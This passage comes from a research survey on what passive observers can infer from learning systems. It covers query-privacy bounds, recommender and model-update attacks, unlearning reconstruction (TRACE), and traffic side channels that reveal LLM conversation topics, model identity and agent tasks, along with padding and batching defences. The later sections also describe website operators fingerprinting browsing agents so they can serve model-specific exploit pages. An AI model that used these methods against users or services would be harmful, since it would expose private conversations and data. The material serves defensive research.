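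*Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) studies a simple version of this problem. A learner looks for an unknown number $X^*$ between 0 and 1, and for each query $q$ it finds out whether $X^*\ge q$. An eavesdropper sees all the queries but none of the replies, and knows the learner's strategy but not its random choices. In one example, a firm tests prices in customer surveys before it launches a product. A competitor can join the surveys and see the test prices, but not how customers as a whole responded.

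The learner's final estimate must be within $\varepsilon/2$ of $X^*$. The eavesdropper succeeds by guessing within $\delta/2$ of $X^*$, and the learner's goal is to keep the probability of this at or below $1/L$, so a larger $L$ means more privacy. This probability is one of several ways to measure leakage. A larger $\delta$ also makes the learner's task harder, because rougher guesses then count as successes.

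Bisection always queries the midpoint of the interval that still contains $X^*$. For $\varepsilon=2^{-20}$, about one millionth, it needs 20 queries, the fewest possible. But each query reveals the reply to the previous one, and the last query is within $\varepsilon$ of $X^*$, so the eavesdropper can use it as an estimate. The learner can instead query a fixed grid of points $\varepsilon$ apart. These queries reveal nothing because they do not depend on the replies, but there are 1,048,575 of them.

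Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, worked out what a private learner needs between these extremes. In their Bayesian setting, $X^*$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the smallest sufficient number of queries is approximately

$$N\approx\log_2\frac{1}{L\delta}+L\log_2\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose $\delta=2^{-10}$ and $L=8$, so that the eavesdropper may come within about 0.0005 of $X^*$ at most one time in eight. The formula gives $7+80=87$ queries, and the proved lower and upper bounds are 70 and 102.

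### Learning first and hiding later

The first term in the formula counts the queries needed for ordinary learning. The learner bisects seven times without hiding its queries, until the remaining interval is $1/128$ wide. This is safe because the interval is still eight times as wide as the range in which a guess would succeed, so an eavesdropper who knows the interval can guess correctly at most one time in eight.

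The learner then cuts this interval into eight pieces of width $2^{-10}$ and queries the seven boundaries between them. It now knows which piece contains $X^*$, but the eavesdropper does not, because the learner would query the same seven boundaries wherever $X^*$ was. Finally, the learner bisects the piece containing $X^*$ ten times, and each time it also submits a query at the same relative position in each of the other seven pieces. The eavesdropper sees eight identical searches and cannot tell which one is real.

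This refinement takes 80 queries, for a total of 94. The approximate formula leaves out the seven boundary queries, but the total is still within the proved bounds. An earlier strategy, which Tsitsiklis and colleagues call replicated bisection, creates the eight pieces at the start and runs decoys throughout. It would need 143 queries here, and many of them would hide information too coarse to help the eavesdropper.

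An eavesdropper can use the same reasoning. To prove their lower bound, Xu and colleagues constructed an eavesdropper who ignores the early queries and guesses from where the later ones fall. The eavesdropper should ignore as many queries as the learner makes in its first phase.

The number of queries needed for privacy depends heavily on $\delta$. When $\delta=2^{-18}$, the learner only has to stop the eavesdropper from coming within $2^{-19}$ of $X^*$, and the formula gives 31 queries, with a proved upper bound of 46. When $\delta=1/8$, the largest value for which the guarantee is possible with $L=8$, the formula gives 136.

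A learner that chooses a small $\delta$ needs fewer queries but leaves cruder estimates unprotected. In the 87-query case, a blind guess would land within 0.0005 of $X^*$ about one time in 1,000, and listening can raise this to one in eight. The decoys also don't hide which interval of width $1/128$ contains $X^*$, so the eavesdropper can estimate $X^*$ to within 0.004. If $X^*$ is the robot's stopping threshold, an attacker can make the robot stop by showing it an obstacle rated just above that interval.

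Privacy takes more queries when the operator sometimes gives the wrong answer. The learner then has to ask repeatedly near $X^*$ to be confident of the result, and it must repeat the decoy questions just as often. Keeping the chance of error below $1/M$ adds a number of queries proportional to $L\log M$.

Privacy appears to require fewer extra queries per number when the learner is finding several numbers at once. With the same $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $L$, finding three numbers takes 60 queries by bisection and about 87 with privacy, or about nine extra queries per number. This is because Xu and colleagues count a breach only when the eavesdropper is close on all three numbers. The learner therefore needs only two candidate locations for each number, since an eavesdropper who guesses between them has a $(1/2)^3=1/8$ chance of getting all three right. The eavesdropper can still get any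 one number right half the time, which may be enough for an attacker who cares about a single threshold.

### A weaker guarantee for fewer queries

Tsitsiklis and colleagues mainly studied a deterministic setting, in which $X^*$ is fixed and nobody assigns probabilities to its possible values. Here the learner must leave the eavesdropper with a set of possible values so spread out that covering it takes at least $L$ intervals of width $\delta$. Xu and colleagues later proved that the required number of queries in the worked case is between 22 and 28, hardly more than bisection needs.

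The 28-query strategy makes eight guesses, each consisting of two queries $\varepsilon$ apart. If $X^*$ lies in the gap between the two, the learner has found it. The learner then hides its success by continuing with a fake search, in which coin flips replace the replies, so the eavesdropper can never rule out any of the eight gaps. The guesses also serve as bisection steps, so after 16 queries a learner that has not yet found $X^*$ has narrowed it down to an interval of width $1/256$. Another 12 queries complete the search.

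The deterministic guarantee protects only against an eavesdropper who has to be right for every possible value, however unlikely, and an attacker only has to be right most of the time. If $X^*$ is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it falls in one of the eight gaps is $8/2^{20}$, or one in 131,072. Otherwise the final search is real, and the last query gives $X^*$ away just as in bisection. Tsitsiklis and colleagues themselves warn that an eavesdropper who accepts a small risk of error can ignore the guesses and follow the later search.

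| Method | Queries in the worked case | What the eavesdropper can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 20 | $X^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ |
| Private learner, deterministic setting | 22 to 28 | With the 28-query strategy, $X^*$ in nearly every case if all values are equally likely |
| Private learner, Bayesian setting | About 87 | An interval of width $1/128$, and the right eighth of it at most one time in eight |
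| Fixed grid | 1,048,575 | Nothing |

### Participants who keep the broadcasts

Few real systems search for a single number, but some send their intermediate results to strangers. In each round of federated learning, the server sends out the current model parameters $w_t$ and combines the participants' updated models into $w_{t+1}$. Xu and colleagues describe an eavesdropper who joins as an ordinary user and records these broadcasts. The last broadcast alone closely approximates the finished model, which the owner may have intended to keep on its own server.

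They treat each broadcast as a query and the participants' combined response as the reply. A participant does not see what the others send, but the next broadcast depends on it, just as the next step of a bisection depends on the last reply. Suppose the server averages the models of $n$ participants with equal weight. Participant $j$, who knows their own contribution $w^j$, can calculate

$$n\,w_{t+1}-w^j=\sum_{i\ne j}w^i$$

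With two participants, this is exactly the other participant's model, but with 1,000 it is the sum of 999 models, and any one person's data has little effect on it.

Security researchers call such a participant honest-but-curious or, in cryptography, a passive adversary. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a trusted server and curious participants who try to reconstruct other people's data with a generative adversarial network. In this network, a generator produces candidate examples and a discriminator evaluates them. The discriminator has the same architecture as the shared model, so a participant could update it with each version of the model that the server broadcasts.

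A curious server is in a stronger position because it receives every update before averaging. The server also had the advantage in earlier membership experiments by Nasr and colleagues. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) considers a server that follows the procedure but tries to reconstruct training data from the individual updates. The paper excludes servers that tamper with the model, partly because participants can detect some of the anomalies this causes.

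What an observer can infer also depends on which parts of the model it sees. Mazzone and colleagues found that attacks that identify members of the training set depend more on a network's later layers, while attacks that reconstruct inputs rely heavily on the first ones. An observer who sees only some of the layers may therefore be able to carry out only one kind of attack.

Unlike an outside observer, the participant and the server both take part in the training. The participant also contributes its own data, so even an honest one slightly influences what it observes.

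### Inferring purchases from public recommendations

An outsider can observe a learning system directly if the system publishes what it has learned. Many shops and media sites publish lists of items that the same customers tend to choose, and update these lists as new transactions arrive. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that changes in such lists can reveal what a particular person has just bought, read or listened to.

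The attacker starts with items the person is known to have chosen, perhaps from public reviews or a profile on another site. Suppose these are five obscure books. When the person adds a sixth, the system associates it slightly more closely with all five at once. The attacker monitors the lists for the five books, and if the same new title appears or rises in most of them together, infers that this person has added it. Obscure books work best because few other people own them. A change in the list for a bestseller is more likely to reflect a general trend.

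The researchers tested the method on four real sites and on a recommender they built from Netflix film ratings. They report yield (the number of inferences) and accuracy (the share that are correct).

| System | People tested | What the attacker already knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch (personal questions) | 5 volunteers with 5 secret answers each | 15 other answers per person | A third of the secret answers, with no errors |
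| LibraryThing (books) | 3 very active users over 4 months | 200 books per person | 58 inferences per person at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
| Last.fm (music) | 9 users, one update of the lists | Each person's 500 most-played tracks | For one user, 557 correct inferences at 21.3% accuracy, or 7 at 70% |
| Amazon | 518 active reviewers, rising to 539 over a month | The items they had reviewed | 787 inferences with at least five supporting items, accuracy unknown |
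| Simulation with Netflix ratings | About 1,570 users over a month | Half of each person's ratings, and how many they made | 4.5% of transactions at 90% accuracy |

The samples from the real sites were very small, and the people in them were often unusually active. On Amazon, the researchers could check an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item. They describe three such cases, which show that the method can work there but not how often. Customers would probably not review embarrassing purchases, so the inferences that matter most for privacy are also the hardest to verify.

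In every test, the attacker began with considerable outside knowledge. Calandrino and colleagues argue that this is not a serious obstacle, since people constantly reveal some of their choices in public. An attacker who is willing to interfere may need much less. If a site bases each customer's recommendations on the most similar other customers, the attacker can create several fake accounts that list the items they know the target has chosen. Each fake account's nearest neighbours are then the other fakes and the target, so any recommended item not already on their lists must have come from the target. About eight known items are enough on a site with hundreds of thousands of users.

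The main method's test on Hunch was also only partly passive, because the attacker sent each volunteer links to chosen questions so that the known and secret answers would enter the site's statistics at about the same time. In the method's tests on other sites, the attacker only collected what any visitor could see.

The attack infers a past event, whereas an ordinary recommender predicts what a person might like. In another experiment on Hunch, with simulated users, the attack got 73.75% of the secret answers right. A predictor that used the site's statistics, but not their changes over time, got 33.75% right. Most of the attack's success therefore came from watching the system learn rather than from general knowledge of what similar people choose.

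The timing of updates mattered too. LibraryThing refreshed its lists daily, so one person's new book might be among only a few changes. Last.fm normally updated about once a month, but during the experiment it made a single update after four months, which mixed each person's listening with that of millions of others. Last.fm was also changing its recommendation method at the time, which may have moved some tracks for unrelated reasons. Researchers developed differential privacy under continual observation to address the privacy risks of this kind of repeated publication.

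### Comparing versions of a model

Owners also update and republish whole models, and the difference between two versions can reveal the data behind the update. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes an early attack of this type, Updates-Leak. The attacker trains many shadow models that imitate the target's updating procedure, and uses them to learn how changes in a model's outputs relate to the examples it was updated on. The attacker then reconstructs the real model's new training examples from the changes in its outputs.

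More recently, Fu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, tried to work out when a known example entered or left a model's training data. They describe a service that trains on its users' recent queries. If a person's questions about an illness entered the training data in March and left in September, those dates could show when the person was ill.

The attacker submits the same example to every version of the model and records how confident each version is in its answer. In one test, confidence soon settled after an example entered the training data but kept fluctuating after the example left. The attacker trains a classifier to recognise such patterns using a series of shadow models, for which the attacker knows when each example entered or left the training data.

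The researchers tested this on a small language model, Pythia-70M, over 80 updates. They measured the attack by its F1 score, which combines the share of inferred membership times that were correct with the share of true ones that the attack found. A perfect score is 100. The attack scored 90.1 with access to every version of the model, 72.8 with half of them and 48.5 with a quarter. The attacker cannot see an example that enters and leaves between two observed versions.

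Fu and colleagues' attacker chooses an input and sends it to every version, so they can call it passive only in the sense that it cannot influence the updates. The attacker must also already have the example whose history it wants to know. A strictly passive observer would need somebody else to submit that example to successive versions and publish the resulting probabilities, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

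When a model's weights are published, an observer can download them and run the model privately, without querying the owner's system or leaving any record beyond the download. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mixture of datasets used to train a model from its weights. Its mean error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2-Small, two older language models, on a scale where 1 is the whole mixture. These errors were 35% and 30% lower than the best competing method's. Such an estimate might show an attacker which kinds of input were rare in the model's training.

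Two sets of weights can reveal much more. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs text that an owner has tried to delete from a language model by unlearning. Unlearning adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular data without retraining it from scratch. The attacker has the weights from before and after the deletion but knows nothing about the deleted text.

The attack first looks at the model's embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The unlearning methods in the study changed the entries for tokens in the deleted text and left the others alone, so comparing the two tables gives the attacker a short list of tokens to work with. The attacker then joins these tokens into candidate sequences, one token at a time, and keeps the sequences with the highest scores on

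$$\mathrm{CFS}(x)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{after}}(x)-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}}(x)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}}(x)^{A}}$$

PPL is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, and the exponent $A$ grows with the length of the sequence. Deleted text should have been likely before the unlearning and much less likely afterwards. With $A=3$, a sentence whose perplexity rises from 2 to 20 scores $18/8=2.25$. A meaningless string whose perplexity rises from 500 to 900 changes more but scores only about 0.000003, because the old model already assigned it a low probability.

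In one test, eight texts at a time were deleted from LLaMA2-7B, an open model, and the attack recovered 95% of them in full. Ranking sequences only by the old model's perplexity recovered 28.75%, so most of the attack's success came from comparing the two models. When 128 texts were deleted at once, the full attack still recovered 71%.

These conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers had trained the models on the texts repeatedly before deleting them. On a smaller model, the share of texts that the attack recovered in full rose from 51.25% after four passes through the training data to 83.75% after six. Text that a model was trained on only once would probably be harder to recover.

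*TRACE* also includes a variant for attackers who cannot see the weights. It needs the probabilities that both versions assign to each token. The attacker must submit candidate sequences to both versions to get these, so the attack is not passive if the owner runs the models. On the smaller model, after five passes, the variant recovered 55% of the texts, compared with 76.25% for the attack that used the weights.

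An outsider can carry out the stronger attack by observation alone only if both sets of weights are public. Companies that keep old versions for audits, or to reverse a faulty update, do not normally let strangers download them. But if a developer releases a model openly and later publishes a version with some data removed, anyone who kept the first download can compare the two, even if the developer has since withdrawn the old version.

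## What encrypted traffic reveals about language models and agents

Suppose the delivery robot talks to customers through a language model that runs on a supplier's server. Someone who records the encrypted connection can see each packet's size, timing and direction, but can't read the words. Researchers have used such records to infer what a person was asking about, which model was answering and what a team of AI agents was working on.

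### Why sizes and times remain visible

Online services normally encrypt their traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). Its usual ciphers scramble the content but keep its length, which McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express as

$$\text{size(ciphertext)}=\text{size(plaintext)}+C$$

where $C$ is a small constant. The cipher itself works as intended. To hide the length as well, the sender would have to add extra data.

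The length of one long message reveals little, but language models usually send their replies in pieces. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) explains that a model needs a short time to compute each token, and that most services stream the reply, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that users don't have to wait for the whole reply. Suppose the robot's reply is "Please step aside", three tokens of 6, 5 and 6 characters including spaces, and $C$ is 100 bytes. If the server sends the reply in one message, an observer records a single size, 117. With streaming, the observer records 106, 105 and 106, and the two time gaps between them. Many other phrases have the same pattern, but a reply of 200 tokens produces 200 sizes and 199 gaps, and far fewer plausible replies fit all of those.

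The gaps between packets vary partly because servers use shortcuts to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a fast method predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Predictable text then tends to arrive in larger groups than unusual text, so packet timing also depends on the content.

### Picking out one sensitive question

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 phrasings of the question with the help of a language model and sent each phrasing 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, once each. Random extra spaces made every query unique, so servers could not reuse stored answers. The researchers then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings and tested them on phrasings not used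 in training.

The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would have scored about 50% in this test. According to the paper's table of results, classifiers scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and lowest for Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71.2%. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100.0% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone.

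Hardly anyone asks about money laundering in ordinary traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic. The projected precision was 100% for 17 models when the classifier identified 5%, 10% or 20% of the conversations on the topic. At that precision, an internet provider could find up to a fifth of the people who asked about money laundering without flagging anyone else.

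This projection is fragile because it depends on a false-alarm rate that the test was too small to measure. If the classifier flags a share $r$ of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, its precision is

$$\frac{r}{r+10{,}000f}$$

The published figures fit a test set with about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among them would give $f\approx0.00043$ and, with $r=0.5$, a precision of 10.5%, which matches the table's figure for four of the models at 50% recall. The entries of 100% therefore mean that the researchers saw no false alarms. With none in 2,340 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.13% at 95% confidence, and the precision at 20% recall could be as low as 1.5%. Even if all 11,716 questions had passed without a false alarm, that precision could be as low as 7%. To show that at least half of the flagged conversations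 were on the topic, the researchers would have needed about 150,000 unrelated questions without a false alarm.

McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively. The choice of comparison questions also matters, because few of the Quora questions asked whether some other financial crime was illegal. The classifier might therefore flag a question about tax evasion just as readily.

The attack is more dependable for watching a few chosen people with a known interest than for searching a whole country's traffic, provided that their conversations resemble the ones in the training data. Suppose one in ten of a law firm's conversations concerns money laundering. With the same recall of 20% and false-alarm rate of 0.13%, about 94% of the flagged conversations would be on the topic. Microsoft, which announced the attack in November 2025, lists possible observers with both broad and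 narrow access, from a state actor at an internet provider to someone on the same Wi-Fi router.

The eavesdropper might also do better than in these tests. When the researchers recorded 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. A real observer could combine several conversations by the same person, which the researchers did not try. But real connections are noisier and more varied than those in a controlled experiment, which would help the user. Making the model's replies more random had no statistically significant effect on the classifiers' performance.

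### From topics to whole conversations

Earlier studies had tried to recover the words of a reply. McDonald and Bar Or describe a 2024 attack by Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky, who inferred the length of each token from packet sizes and used a language model to write plausible sentences with matching token lengths. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that this attack reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%. Carlini and Nasr, also in 2024, used changes in the speed of generation instead. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces a later summary of work on speculative decoding, in which an eavesdropper identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four versions of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. When replies were more random, it ranged from 24% to 99.6%.

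In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover both the question and the reply. Their attacker first uses the target service as an ordinary customer and stores thousands of conversations and the traffic they produced. After recording a victim's traffic, the attacker looks up the stored conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model uses these as examples to write a reply whose tokens fit the victim's packet sizes, and a second model guesses the question. The attacker then sends the guesses to the service and keeps those whose traffic best matches the victim's.

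NetEcho is only partly passive, because the attacker queries the service but never touches the victim's connection. The company might notice the extra queries, but the customer whose traffic was recorded would not.

Zhang and colleagues report that about 95% of their attacks succeeded, counting a recovery as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original. This threshold was easy to meet on their medical data, because the questions followed a template and the stored examples were already about 94% similar in meaning to the victim's question before any recovery began. The full attack raised this similarity to at most 96%. The results on the legal data were more convincing, as the character-by-character similarity of the replies rose from 42% to between 49% and 94%, depending on the service. The questions remained much harder to recover, and their similarity in meaning rose from 47%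 to between 54% and 58%.

The attack cost only about $55 in fees for 1,200 conversations, plus the use of the researchers' own computers. However, the attacker knew the type of application and had collected examples of similar conversations. Someone who asks a legal chatbot to review a standard clause is much more exposed to this attack than someone who describes an unusual family dispute.

### Identifying the model and the kind of request

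An opponent preparing an attack on the robot may care more about the model than about any particular conversation. In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published recordings of 60,000 interactions in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models. The prompts covered summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. The observer saw only the time, size and direction of each packet.

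The researchers mostly used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct identifications across the possible answers so that a common answer doesn't dominate the score. The figures in the paper's abstract are higher than those in its detailed experiments.

| What the observer infers | Possible answers | Guessing | Abstract | Detailed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
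| The category of the request | 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% from replies alone |
| The task of a team of agents | 10 | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

The 95.7% figure comes from an experiment that recorded each model answering each prompt only once. The two sets of figures may also reflect different versions of the data, since the abstract lists 2,838 runs by agent teams and the methods section lists 3,970. In both sets of figures, the observer did far better than guessing.

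The most useful clue to the model's identity was the pattern of bursts, or uninterrupted runs of packets in one direction. Burst statistics alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, compared with only 30.2% for the total amount and direction of traffic. Burst sizes also ranked first in a separate estimate of leakage in bits.

The classifier recognises the whole service, including its software. It distinguished two models built on the same underlying network, Qwen3-14B, almost perfectly, which suggests that further training had changed how they write. But the smallest burst in a given model's replies was often the same size every time, and the ten models had eight different sizes among them. Pouryousef and colleagues think that closing messages or other metadata from the server software may explain this. If so, part of the fingerprint could disappear when a company changes that software,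 even if it keeps the model.

Recognising the category of a request was harder. The size of the outgoing message alone gave 51.7% accuracy, largely because some categories had much longer prompts. The researchers therefore concentrated on the replies, which gave 67.4% accuracy on prompts the classifier had not seen. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, since answers to both tend to have several similar steps. With only ten prompts per category, the benchmark covers a narrow range of questions. Recording each prompt a thousand times across the ten models shows clearly how replies to that prompt vary, but provides little evidence about other prompts.

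The models were also small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. Large commercial services spread their work over many machines and may group or pad tokens, which could make their traffic harder to recognise.

Pouryousef and colleagues also assumed a closed set, meaning that the model in use was always one of the candidates. Accuracy stayed high as the number of candidates grew, falling from 98.5% with five to 92.2% with twenty. But a classifier trained on twenty models will classify the traffic as one of them even if the robot uses a twenty-first, so an opponent could prepare for the wrong model without realising it.

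Changes in how people used the models had a larger effect. Adding instructions before and after each prompt lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the randomness of the replies lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. These tests used a classifier trained on the original conditions, but an opponent who expected the changes could collect new examples to train on.

A real eavesdropper would have an advantage because they could see network addresses, all of which the benchmark hid. A server's address often reveals which company runs it. The eavesdropper would then only have to distinguish between that company's models, although these may also be the most alike.

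### Teams of agents

Agents produce more traffic than a single conversation because they call a model repeatedly, use tools and pass results to each other. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded traffic from teams of two to five agents working on tasks such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts and clinical reasoning. All the agents used the same small model, so differences between models could not reveal the task. The observer saw the traffic between each agent and the model, but not the messages between agents.

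When the researchers removed every measure of size or volume, the order and timing of the agents' calls still identified the task 54.0% of the time for teams whose members all talked to each other and 58.7% of the time for teams with a central planner.

An observer may be able to record traffic from only some of the agents, perhaps because the others run in another building. Traffic from one agent was enough to identify the task 66.5% of the time in teams where all the agents exchanged messages with each other, and 78.0% of the time in teams with a planner. With traffic from up to four agents, these figures rose to 84.3% and 85.9%. A company that hides the traffic of most of its agents may therefore still reveal the team's task.

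The observer did need examples from a similarly organised team of agents. A classifier was right about 83% of the time when trained and tested on the same form of organisation, but only 52% of the time when trained on one form and tested on the other. An outsider often won't know how a company has organised its agents.

The results are less alarming for agents with real tools. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,114 recordings of agents doing 20 kinds of task, including web searches and software repair. They grouped the tasks into five scenarios and tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis. The best method identified the scenario 72.7% of the time and the worst 43.1%, while always naming the most common scenario would have been right about a third of the time. Across all methods, 35.1% of the recordings of agents assessing scientific evidence were misclassified as general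 question answering, because both involve searching and then writing an answer.

Individual steps were harder still to recognise. With 47 types of step, accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2%, and nearly all the correct answers were for the ten most common types. An opponent who wanted to interfere with one rare step, such as a password change, would get little help from these methods.

Li and colleagues also tried to detect agents that were carrying out cyberattacks. All 13 methods were right more than 90% of the time, but only 20 of the 209 test recordings were malicious, so a method that called every recording harmless would also have exceeded 90%. Seven methods missed more than half of the malicious recordings. They did well when the agent attacked a website directly, which produces distinctive traffic, and much worse when it wrote malicious code, which resembles ordinary programming.

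These results are less favourable to an eavesdropper than the 86% for agent teams, partly because real tools connect to many websites. Keeping only the traffic to and from the model raised accuracy in recognising the scenario by 5.6 percentage points on average. An eavesdropper on the link between an agent and its model may therefore recognise the scenario more accurately than one who records all of the agent's traffic. Recognising a particular agent product may also be easier than recognising its task. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1 for an earlier attempt to recognise agent products.

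### Padding, batching and injected packets

A service can disguise its traffic in several ways. Padding adds random characters to each piece of the reply, so the size of the piece no longer shows the length of the token. Batching sends several tokens together, which leaves fewer sizes and time gaps to record. Packet injection mixes in dummy packets that the user's device ignores. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was very exposed and unusually hard to protect.

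| Countermeasure | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Even reductions this small can matter when the target is rare. In the main experiment, every model with an AUPRC above 97% had a projected precision of 100% at 10% recall, while those between 89% and 94% had at most 2.3%. McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably reduced the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk with current techniques. However, one false alarm in the test set would produce a precision of 2.3% at 10% recall, so the difference between the two groups is as uncertain as the 100% figures.

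Each countermeasure leaves something visible. Padding does not change packet timing. In the simulation, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most models, but two Qwen models that already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time were still among the 17 most exposed in the main experiment. Injecting packets lowered the size-based score from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but did not help Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time.

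Zhang and colleagues simulated a simpler form of injection that copied existing packets to random places. Adding up to 20% more packets lowered their accuracy in recognising topics by only about two percentage points on average. When they doubled the number of packets, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%, with ten possible topics. A service that adds only a few dummy packets may therefore increase its traffic for little protection. They also found that padding removed most of the information revealed by token lengths. For GPT-4o's API, where timing revealed almost nothing about the topic, padding would reduce accuracy on medical questions from 73% to about 11%. For DeepSeek's own chatbot, timing alone still gave 73% accuracy.

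### What providers have deployed

Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, added random padding in 2024, after the attack by Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky. McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

OpenAI now pads streamed replies by default. Developers who trust the network can switch the padding off to save bandwidth, according to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*. When Microsoft announced the attack, iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used it outside research.

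A provider's fix may not protect the people who use products built on its models. Typically, the provider sends the reply to a company's server, which passes it on to the customer. Zhang and colleagues found that common software for such servers removes the padding or splits up the batches and sends the customer one token at a time. Of the seven arrangements they examined in 2025, only the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves combined padding with batching all the way to the user. With GPT-4o, an eavesdropper recognised the topic of medical conversations 73% of the time on the link between the provider and the company's server, and 92% of the time on the link to the customer.

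The delivery company could have the same problem if its supplier pads every reply but the company's own server then forwards the words to the robot one by one. Somebody near the robot could still record the length of each word.

It is less clear how exposed the main services were by late 2026. McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results before the fixes, on models that providers have since replaced. In November 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI* still described traffic from language models as highly informative, but it relied on earlier measurements. More recent recordings by Li and colleagues show that agents' calls to a model still reveal something about the agents' work, but not whether an attack on a padded chatbot would still succeed.

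### What an opponent gains

All of these studies infer information from encrypted traffic, but none uses it to attack the model, the agents or the user. When a conversation is private, the inference itself may be harmful, as when a government identifies people who ask about a protest. An opponent who wants to manipulate the robot would still have to use the information in a later attack.

Identifying the model helps an opponent most directly, because they can then look up prompts known to work against it. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) develop this argument for agents that browse the web in *Known By Their Actions*. Their observer is a website operator, who sees clicks, scrolls and pauses instead of encrypted packets. In tests with 14 models and four sets of tasks, the operator could recognise some models with an F1 score of up to 96%.

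The operator could then show the visiting agent a page written to exploit that model's weaknesses and show everyone else the normal page. An inspector who used a different model would see only the normal page. Lugoloobi and colleagues also describe pages that would make a particular model reason at great length, which would increase its owner's bill. They did not carry out these attacks, so it remains unclear how much more damage a page would do if its author knew which model was visiting.

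Unlike an eavesdropper, a website operator can also put text in front of the agent. Someone who records the robot's encrypted connection can't insert words into it without breaking the encryption. To use a prompt that works on the robot's model, they would have to reach the robot another way, perhaps by speaking to it on the pavement.

Even the operator's advantage depends on some prior knowledge. The classifier had to be trained with the same harness, the software that connects a model to the browser. With a different harness, accuracy fell almost to chance, although training on both harnesses restored most of it. The operator also had difficulty recognizing when a model was not among the candidates. Random delays between actions made the original classifier less accurate, but retraining it on delayed recordings largely reversed the loss. A provider that tests its padding only against a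 classifier that hasn't been retrained could therefore overestimate the protection.

Identifying the model is less useful to an opponent who has an attack that works on many models, as some jailbreaks do, because the opponent can try it without knowing which model is in use. Identification is more useful when attempts require substantial resources or are likely to raise an alarm.

Knowing the topic or task could help an opponent choose a target and a moment. Someone who learned that a company's agents had started to review a contract could send a misleading document before they finished. But the opponent must recognise the task before it ends, and most of these classifiers used complete recordings. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a website operator's average F1 score for identifying the model was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. An eavesdropper who needs most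 of a task's traffic to recognise it would often be too late to interfere. Complete recordings are more useful when the agents have a routine, since an opponent who finds that they review contracts every Monday can prepare for the next review.

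## How leakage from observation is measured

The accuracy of a traffic classifier depends on the classifier, the number of candidates and how common each one is. To compare observation channels, or to estimate how bad a future attack could be, researchers need a measure of leakage that describes the channel itself. Most such measures come from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) notes that most work in this field considers attackers who only observe. Its measures therefore suit passive observation.

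### Three models and one burst of packets

The measures treat the system as a channel that takes a secret $X$ as input and produces an observation $Y$. The probabilities $P(y\mid x)$ describe how often each secret produces each observation. The secret could be the delivery robot's stopping threshold, tonight's route or the language model that generates its speech.

Suppose the robot's supplier runs one of three models, and the observer records whether a reply starts with a small, medium or large burst of packets. Model A always starts with a small burst. Model B starts with a medium burst three quarters of the time and a large one otherwise. Model C starts with a small or a medium burst equally often. (The numbers are adapted from an example by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*.)

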